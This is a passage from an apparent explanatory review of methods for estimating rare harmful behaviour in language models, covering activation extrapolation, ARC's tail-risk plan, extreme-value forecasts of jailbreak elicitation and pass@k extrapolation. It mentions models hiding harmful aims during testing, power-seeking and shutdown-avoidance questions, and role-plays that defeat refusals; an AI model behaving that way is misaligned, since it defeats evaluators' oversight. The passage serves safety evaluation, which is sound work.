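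The table shows typical errors on the benchmark as factors, so 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low. These are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the eight prompt sources. The first results column is for giving the same estimate for every token, and the second is for a simple method that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

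| Layers | Same answer every time | Bell curve | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Searching for prompts gave the most accurate estimates. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the research, says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS, but that the researchers were more interested in activation extrapolation.

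However, these figures overstate how accurate every method would be in practice. Several methods often estimated a rate of exactly zero, for which the researchers' measures of error are undefined. The researchers therefore adjusted each estimate x to axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c for each method and prompt source to fit the true rates of the other tokens. An evaluator estimating the rate of a rare event wouldn't have true rates to fit.

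### Multilevel splitting among activations

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and added a new method. It uses multilevel splitting, which resembles multiplying the pass rates of milestones, except that the algorithm chooses the intermediate levels.

Each activation has a margin, the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target token has the top score when the margin reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary prompts, nearly all with margins well below zero. It sets the first level so that about 40% of them are above it, discards the rest, and copies the remaining ones until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy at random in 900 small steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. It repeats this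 process with higher levels until the level reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each level. Since 0.4¹⁵ is about 10⁻⁶, an event with a rate of one in a million takes about 15 levels.

Moving the copies realistically requires knowing how probable each activation is. Nobody has a formula for this, so Parulekar and Liu used an approximate distribution, which they call the prior. It treats the 512 whitened numbers as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values more common. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under this approximate distribution, so the estimate can be wrong even if the sampling works perfectly.

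The choice of distribution can matter enormously. The researchers tested several versions on 12 tokens with the hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model.

| Distribution of each number | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, very heavy tails (3 degrees of freedom) | 0 of 12 |
| Student-t, as used in the main test (5) | 1 of 12 |
| Student-t, lighter tails (10) | 6 of 12 |
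| Bell curve | 11 of 12 |

On two other prompt sources, the choice made little difference. Parulekar and Liu chose the distribution for the main test using tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to measure by counting. An evaluator could do the same with a new model, but would have to assume that a distribution that works at rates near 10⁻⁴ also works near 10⁻⁸.

In the main test, the two search methods often found no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and returned estimates of zero. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Their standard deviation was 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and prompt source, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

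Repeating the estimate would not reveal these errors. When the researchers ran splitting five times on the same token, the results typically agreed to within about 25%. A confidence interval calculated from that scatter would be narrow, even though the estimate might be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD, and three to seven times as long as the search methods.

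### When underestimates cost more

To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss function, which gives each estimate a penalty according to how wrong it is. They wanted one that works for estimates of zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For a true rate p and an estimate e, their loss is:

L(p, e) = p^(α−2) × ∫ (from p to e) (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral adds up a penalty over every value t between the true rate and the estimate. The term (t + ε)^(−α) is largest near zero, so a larger α penalizes underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the true rate is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that evaluators who are unsure of the true rate minimize their expected penalty by reporting the rate they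 expect on average.

When α is 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same loss. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula becomes p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, the loss Wu and Hilton used. The table shows how quickly the losses under the two settings diverge when ε is zero.

| Size of error | α = 1.5, too high or too low | α = 2, too high | α = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
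| 100 times | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

At α = 2, one estimate 1,000 times too low adds as much loss as about 170 estimates 1,000 times too high. This asymmetry reverses the ranking of the two activation methods. The next table gives the average losses for these methods and the search methods.

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
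| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

Splitting does better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. Splitting's advantage is mostly on the rarest tokens. For rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD does better on the two- and four-layer models. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD does better on all three models because it tends to overestimate.

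QLD's estimates can still be far too low, so they aren't upper bounds. At α = 2, an overestimate on this benchmark can't have a loss above 20, since even an estimate of 100% for an event with a rate of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of 19.7. QLD's average loss was above 20 for seven of the 24 combinations of model and prompt source, so each of those seven included at least one underestimate. For the hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model, the average loss was about 14,600, so at least one estimate there must have been more than 14,000 times too low.

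The search methods ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in this one, mainly because their estimates of zero were not converted to positive numbers before scoring. How badly they do depends on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and over 3,000 if it is 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD program, which improved its results.

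Even the best losses in the table are high. All the true rates lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so always answering 10⁻⁷ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, the loss would never exceed about 16, which is lower than every method's average on every model. At α = 2, always answering 10⁻⁶ would also beat all of those averages, with a loss of at most 6.7. Choosing these fixed answers requires knowing the range in advance, which an evaluator wouldn't know for a real event. Still, the comparison suggests that none of the methods is yet accurate enough to tell whether a rate is closer to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸.

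### Estimating the risk of catastrophe from a model's structure

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, which has spent several years on this problem. The center kept working on activation methods after the search methods did better, partly because developers could also use an estimate in training, adjusting a model to lower its estimated probability of doing something harmful. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on activations might reduce the rate of failures that nobody has found.

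Mark Xu set out the wider plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). The plan assumes there is a detector, a neural network that reads a model's proposed action and outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The model and the detector together form one large network, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when an action has all 20 of a set of features. If each feature is present in one action in 100, and they are independent, the detector outputs 1 at a rate of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could measure that rate by sampling whole actions, but a few thousand samples would be enough to estimate how often each feature occurs.

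Xu argues that rough estimates could still help detect a model that hides harmful aims during testing. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally and act harmfully in a test. Such failures might be far too rare to observe, but still much more common than a harmless model carrying out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. An estimate would only need to be accurate enough to tell these two cases apart.

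One way to estimate the probability of a rare output is to follow the distribution of activations through the network. The evaluator starts with a distribution of inputs, estimates how the first layer changes it, and approximates the result with a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal distribution. The evaluator then repeats these steps for each later layer. Xu thinks this approach has two fundamental flaws.

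The first is that it doesn't capture how the network computed each number. For example, a network's first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same property again and output 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the true rate is 100%. But a simple distribution can't represent the link between the input and the first answer, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and gives 50%.

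The second flaw concerns activations that no input could produce. If the approximate distribution includes them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If the distribution leaves them out, it corresponds to some distribution of real inputs, so it assigns zero probability to a catastrophe unless it includes an input that causes one. The evaluator therefore still has to search for such inputs.

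Any method of this kind also faces a limit, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm can do it for every program. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this limit by using information about how training produced the model. If training built a rare harmful behaviour into the model, a second process running alongside training might be able to record why the behaviour is there.

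The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turned this hope into a more precise conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that for any network there is an explanation, no longer than the network's list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to work from the network's structure and can't just extrapolate from examples. The explanation would be written for a computer, and a person might not understand any of it.

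Estimating the probability of rare events requires doing better than random sampling. The researchers expect that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

### Results for random networks

The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a fixed nonlinear function. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu of the earlier benchmark.) The weights are random, and the inputs follow a standard bell curve.

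Their method calculates how each layer changes the distribution's cumulants, without running any inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a multivariate bell curve. In a network with n units per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. For networks of fixed depth and a certain class of nonlinear functions, the researchers proved that the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error.

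They also tested the method on rare events, using networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and estimating how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a threshold. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. With that many inputs, counting how often the event occurs becomes worse than guessing zero once the rate falls below about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The new method's typical error was under 30% at rates 100 times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It beat the alternatives until rates were nearly 10,000 times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

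This is much more accurate than anything in the language-model benchmark, but the 30% is an average over many random networks, not a bound for any single network. The method also does worse in deeper networks. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would beat sampling again in a wider network.

More importantly, training makes weights non-random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees stop applying once training begins. They propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work.

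The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since launched a public contest, announced on its blog, to improve the algorithms for random networks. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its longer-term plan still includes estimating the frequency of catastrophe and then training against signs of deception.

### How far this is from an agent

The language models in these tests have at most four layers and 512 activations at each position, and Parulekar and Liu note that nobody has checked whether their results hold for modern models. The event is also unusually simple, because it is the output of a single token, which a developer could block with a filter.

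The final activations at each step determine the probabilities of only one token, so no region of them corresponds to success at the server task, where the agent writes thousands of tokens while websites and programs respond to it. To apply activation extrapolation directly, an evaluator would have to treat the whole trial as one calculation, including the random choice of each token, the outside servers and the grader. Part of this is possible in principle. Wu and Hilton point out that "writes buggy code" becomes a precisely defined event if another language model reads the code and answers yes or no, but nobody can write a hosting company's identity checks as layers of a network.

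An evaluator could run QLD and splitting on real prompts because both methods need only a sample of activations, but nobody has yet shown how accurate they would be. Other methods are harder to apply to real prompts. ITGIS needs prompts whose tokens are independent, which real requests never are, and following cumulants through a network requires a formula for the distribution of inputs.

Any such estimate would depend on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one in its far tail. The fit may assign probability to activations that no prompt can produce, or miss combinations that real prompts produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and recommend checking them against real prompts. Checking a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly would take about a billion prompts just to see the event once.

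## Extrapolating from the attempts one can afford

Activation methods fit a distribution to a model's internal numbers and extend it beyond the values that any test prompt produced. An evaluator can also extrapolate success rates directly, by measuring how they change as a small test grows and continuing the trend. This requires only the model's answers or their probabilities, so researchers have tried it on full-sized models. The evaluator can extrapolate across prompts, from a thousand in a test to the millions that users write, or across repeated attempts at a task, from ten to ten thousand.

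### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and none produces the harmful behaviour. Each prompt still has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour on a given try, and some of these probabilities are much higher than others. Jones and colleagues use the highest ones to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of prompts from the same source.

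Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives rough values for Q(100) and Q(1,000), and the aim is to find, say, Q(100,000). The method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The method then assumes that among the highest scores, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

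log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. By definition, one prompt in n scores above the score for Q(n), written Q_ψ(n). Setting S to 1/n gives:

−log n = a Q_ψ(n) + b

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The formula in the paper has −b where this one has +b, which doesn't follow from the line and is probably a misprint. The last step turns the score back into a probability:

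Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n)))

On such a line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and it should shrink by a third again each time n grows tenfold.

| Prompts, n | Size of the exponent | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
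| 100 | 9 | 10⁻⁹ | test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% | forecast |

The worst prompt in the test would need about a million tries to produce the behaviour, while the worst of 100,000 prompts should need about 500. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If Q(1,000) had been 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast probability for 100,000 prompts would have been about 37 times lower. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

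The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types of distribution. For the first type, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the maximum exceeds a large value x is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of that expression is a straight line in x. The tail of the second type falls off more slowly, and the tail of the third stops at a fixed upper limit.

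Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training. The logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute rises, and searching through more prompts is a bit like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the line but doesn't prove it right. The theorem also describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether 1,000 prompts are enough to reach the straight part of the tail.

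### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the forecast tail to calculate three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts in use. Their forecast for it is Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. If Q(n) equals τ, the share is 1/n.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets a single answer. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

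Q(n) isn't an upper bound on the worst-query risk, even if the line is exactly right. Each prompt has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n), so at least one of n prompts will exceed it about 63% of the time. To get a value that the worst of n prompts has a 95% chance of staying below, an evaluator needs roughly Q(20n). In the example above, that raises the figure for 100,000 prompts from 0.2% to 2.7%.

### How close the forecasts came

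The main test concerned 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts about each, all meant to draw out a particular piece of information. For most of the tests, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would reply with one fixed sentence containing that information, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts, then forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p.

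The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The figures for behaviour frequency use the probability of a single keyword instead of the whole sentence. The aggregate risk covers up to 500,000 prompts.

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
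| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. That makes it better for safety decisions, but 34% is still too often for it to be much use as an upper bound.

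Larger tests reduced the typical error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. The log-normal fit barely improved, probably because ordinary prompts dominate it however many there are. Part of the remaining error comes from chance in which prompts the test contains. Averaging forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets reduced their error from 0.8 to 0.4 powers of ten, but an evaluator who can run only one test set can't do this.

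A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, since a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest rate in the test set. When the worst prompt's rate was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time. But 500 answers are too few to measure rates far below one in 500, so this accuracy is weak evidence about rates near 10⁻⁶.

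They also tested forecasts of behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by about 15%, and were too low 24% of the time. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were again off by about a factor of ten. The researchers caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended situation.

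Another experiment used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed computing budget, where the better model needed 10 to 100 times as much computing as the other. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. They were more accurate when the choice mattered more, reaching 79% where the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Such forecasts are probably better suited to this use than to setting an upper bound, because a wrong answer only wastes some computing time.

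The larger sets had at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six powers of ten, about twice as many as any forecast they checked. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, and it needs a good estimate of each one's elicitation probability, which the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could provide with less compute.

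### Two populations with the same average

The fitted line can fail completely when a small group of prompts differs from the rest. Suppose every prompt in population A has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶. In population B, one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻², and the others never produce the behaviour. The average is 10⁻⁶ in both.

| Quantity | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
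| Average rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Aggregate risk, 100,000 random prompts | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Behaviour frequency above 0.1% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst of 100,000 prompts | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |

A sample of 1,000 prompts from population B has a 90% chance of containing no bad prompt. A sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain about ten, so its worst prompt is 10,000 times as bad as the worst in population A. The aggregate risk is the same in both populations, assuming nobody finds a bad prompt and repeats it.

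An evaluator who could measure elicitation probabilities exactly would notice that B's ordinary prompts are at zero instead of 10⁻⁶. If those prompts were also at 10⁻⁶, and only the one in 10,000 had a higher probability, B's average would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Even with perfect measurements, 90% of tests with 1,000 prompts would look exactly like tests of A, because every prompt would score 10⁻⁶. The natural forecast from such a test for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be 10⁻⁶, which is right for A but 10,000 times too low for B.

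Extreme value theory doesn't rule this out, because its theorem doesn't apply to a population with just two possible scores. If the bad prompts had slightly different elicitation probabilities, the theorem could apply, but only to samples large enough to contain many of them. Real populations may well have such groups of bad prompts. For example, a certain language, file format or role-play might stop a model from refusing, and few prompts in a test would use it.

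### More attempts at the same tasks

Evaluators also extrapolate across repeated attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with success rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. If an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, an unbiased estimate is:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

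This estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n attempts made, that contain at least one success. It requires n to be at least k, so estimating pass@10,000 would take at least 10,000 attempts at every task.

Forecasts beyond n attempts rely on a regularity in how the average behaves. For one task, the chance of failing k times in a row falls exponentially as k grows. The average over many tasks can fall much more slowly, because the easy tasks drop out first and the hard ones remain. After k attempts, most of the remaining failures come from tasks with success rates below about 1/k. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, set out the condition for a power law, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had derived a year earlier. If the share of tasks with success rates below x is about Cxᵅ for small x, the average chance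 of failure after k attempts is about:

C Γ(α + 1) k⁻ᵅ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If tasks' success rates are spread evenly between zero and one, for example, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1). This is 9% after ten attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. For a single task with a success rate of 50%, the chance falls to 0.1% after ten attempts.

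Many researchers have fitted a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extended it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this works badly with small samples and often predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors aren't independent, and some points are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve may also follow a different power law from the later part, because a large term in the failure rate that shrinks quickly as k grows can hide a smaller term that shrinks slowly. A small sample then shows only the large term.

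Kazdan and colleagues instead model how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that each task's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and then calculate:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

B is the beta function, a standard integral. Pass@1,000 depends heavily on how much success rates vary between tasks. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, the average success rate is about 1% and pass@1,000 is 37%. If every task had a success rate of 1%, pass@1,000 would be over 99.99%.

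They also divide the attempts unevenly among tasks, giving each new one to the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hard tasks determine pass@k when k is large. This helps most when a benchmark has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. When nearly all the tasks are hard, as in a test for dangerous capabilities, it's almost the same as spreading attempts evenly.

The researchers tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks. Its forecasts of pass@k for k up to 1,000 were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error. An earlier way of fitting a beta distribution consistently underestimated pass@k for large k, which understates the risk when the task is harmful.

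The records can't show whether a task's success rate is 10⁻⁵ or zero, and Kazdan and colleagues say this prevents them from checking their method for rates below about 10⁻⁴. They also warn that even with unlimited attempts, the forecast may not approach the true pass@k, because the beta distribution may have the wrong shape.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows a mixture of up to four beta distributions and adds confidence intervals. The paper uses 104 combinations of models and benchmarks in mathematics and science, with 80 recorded attempts per task. Forecasts of the average of pass@1 to pass@60 from ten attempts per task had a typical error of 2.9 percentage points, while treating each task's observed success rate as its true rate gave an error of 5.1 points. With five attempts at each of 30 competition problems, the 95% intervals contained the reference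 value for all 20 models but were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct estimates of pass@k were better once the number of attempts per task reached k.

These methods need some successes. If every attempt at every task fails, the beta distribution that best fits the counts puts all its weight at zero, so the forecast is zero for every k. The method of Jones and colleagues has an advantage here because it can start from elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁹ on prompts that have never produced a harmful answer. But those probabilities are hard to obtain for an agent's long trials.

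### What a fixed number of attempts leaves open

The shape of the distribution matters because the data can't fully determine it. With one attempt per task, an evaluator can't distinguish a benchmark where every task has a 50% success rate from one where half the tasks always succeed and half never do, because both give 50% successes however many tasks there are. But pass@2 is 75% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second. Similarly, one answer per prompt can't distinguish populations A and B, however many prompts are used.

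Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. With n attempts per task, the chance of any particular number of successes is a polynomial in p of degree n. We can therefore use the counts to estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but not the averages of higher powers. When k is greater than n, pass@k also depends on those higher powers, so two populations can produce identical data and have different values of pass@k. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise, but estimating the higher ones requires more attempts per task.

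They calculated how much this matters in practice, using some of the same records of 10,000 attempts per task. They treated the recorded frequencies as true rates and worked out every value of pass@1,000 that would fit the results of a test with 16 or 64 attempts per task and an unlimited number of tasks. They reported the chance of failure, converted here to the chance of success in the table.

| Tasks and model | Reference pass@1,000 | Possible values from 16 attempts | Possible values from 64 attempts |
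|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Mathematics competitions, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92% to over 99.9% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

With 64 attempts, the data are almost enough to determine the answer. This is encouraging for ordinary benchmarks, but success rates between about 1/k and 1/n are still difficult to estimate, because they are too low to show up in n attempts but high enough to matter in k uses. For 64 attempts and a million uses, that range is from about 1.6% down to one in a million, which probably includes most of the rates that worry a safety evaluator.

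A smooth curve can miss an isolated case, as it did with the school mathematics problems. Llama-3-70B solved one of the 127 problems in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. A beta distribution fitted to 64 attempts per problem predicted that 1,000 attempts would all fail on 0.001% of problems, whereas the rate calculated from the records is about 0.2%. The error is harmless here because the model nearly always succeeds at either rate. In a safety test, however, a smooth curve could miss one vulnerable prompt among thousands of resistant ones and make the model look much safer than it is.

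### Repeated attempts by agents

Most of this work uses records of single answers, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) studies agents. It uses 507 simulated business tasks, such as booking and banking support, to compare Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra training by reinforcement learning. In banking support, the training raised the average success rate for one attempt from 48% to 62%. But over all the tasks, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the agent had five attempts, and it almost disappeared with 20. The training seems mostly to have made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. An agent that looks much weaker in single attempts may therefore be nearly as capable when it can try repeatedly.

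Both versions failed every attempt at 35 of the 507 tasks. For such tasks, the estimate of pass@k is zero, and so is its standard error under the usual formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading that zero standard error as certainty. These tasks are the most like the server task, and the estimates are least informative about them.

Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have the same success rate, and they explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts. The forecast would probably be too low for an agent that learns from its errors or keeps its progress.

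### What a fitted tail can bound

A test gives a good lower bound on the worst-query risk even without a fitted curve. If an evaluator tests m random prompts and n more arrive from the same source, the highest elicitation probability is equally likely to belong to any of them. The chance that the worst new prompt is at least as bad as the worst test prompt is therefore at least n/(n + m). With 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 new ones, this bound is 99%. A fitted tail also estimates how much worse the worst new prompt will be. A high forecast is a good reason to test more or to delay a release.

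Upper bounds are much weaker without an assumption about the tail. Suppose an evaluator measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 random prompts exactly and finds that all are below 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all prompts could still be above that level. Those prompts might produce the behaviour every time, so the upper bound on the average rate is also about 0.3%, even though each measurement was exact.

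The same is true of repeated attempts. Singh and Singh give an interval for pass@k that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. If a test makes n attempts at each of N randomly chosen tasks and all of them fail, its upper end at 95% confidence, with all the error on that side, is:

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(nN)), for k ≥ n

With 16 failed attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, pass@1,000 is at most 17%. To show that a million attempts at a randomly chosen task have at most a 1% chance of producing even one success, the evaluator would need about 300 million failed attempts, the same number that simple counting requires.

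A fitted tail can give a much lower figure from the same data, but only by assuming that the prompts or tasks outside the test follow the same pattern as those inside it. The evaluator can test this assumption on a small scale by fitting the curve to 100 prompts and checking the forecast against the other 900. That would catch a badly chosen curve, but it would usually miss a group of unusual prompts that makes up one in 10,000. Finding at least one prompt from such a group with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random prompts.

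## What can be proved about a rare outcome

A fitted tail depends on an assumption about untested prompts or attempts. For a single prompt, a proof could in principle avoid that assumption. Anyone with full access to a language model can compute the probability of every possible next token, so they could list every possible answer, check each one for harm, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

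### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that starts from an empty answer and adds one token at each branch. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per answer, the tree has more than 10⁶⁶⁰ complete answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a single refusal shows only that one path through the tree is harmless. The other paths may still have a good deal of probability.

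*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a user asks a model for a command that lists files. The model begins its answer with "ls" 60% of the time, "echo" 15%, "rm" 12%, "chmod" 5%, and other openings the rest of the time. The harm test flags any answer that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes who may use them) or the location of the password file.

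After one run of the model, the harm rate must be at least 17%, because answers that begin with "rm" or "chmod" make up 17% of the probability and fail the test whatever comes next. The upper bound takes more runs, because an answer that begins with "ls" could still contain "rm" later, so it has to be checked to the end. After four more runs, the most likely commands found to be harmless account for 58% of the probability, so the harm rate is at most 42%.

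At every stage of such a search:

harmful probability found ≤ p ≤ harmful probability found + probability not yet checked

The lower bound is never too high, because unchecked answers can only add to it. A search for harmful answers can therefore skip most of the possible answers and stop at any time. The upper bound must count every unchecked answer as harmful, so proving that p is at most 10⁻⁶ means showing that all but a millionth of the probability is harmless. Suppose the model typically gives its chosen token a 50% probability. A particular 128-token answer then has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so more than 10³⁸ answers would have to be checked to cover nearly all of the probability.

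### A guided search for harmful answers

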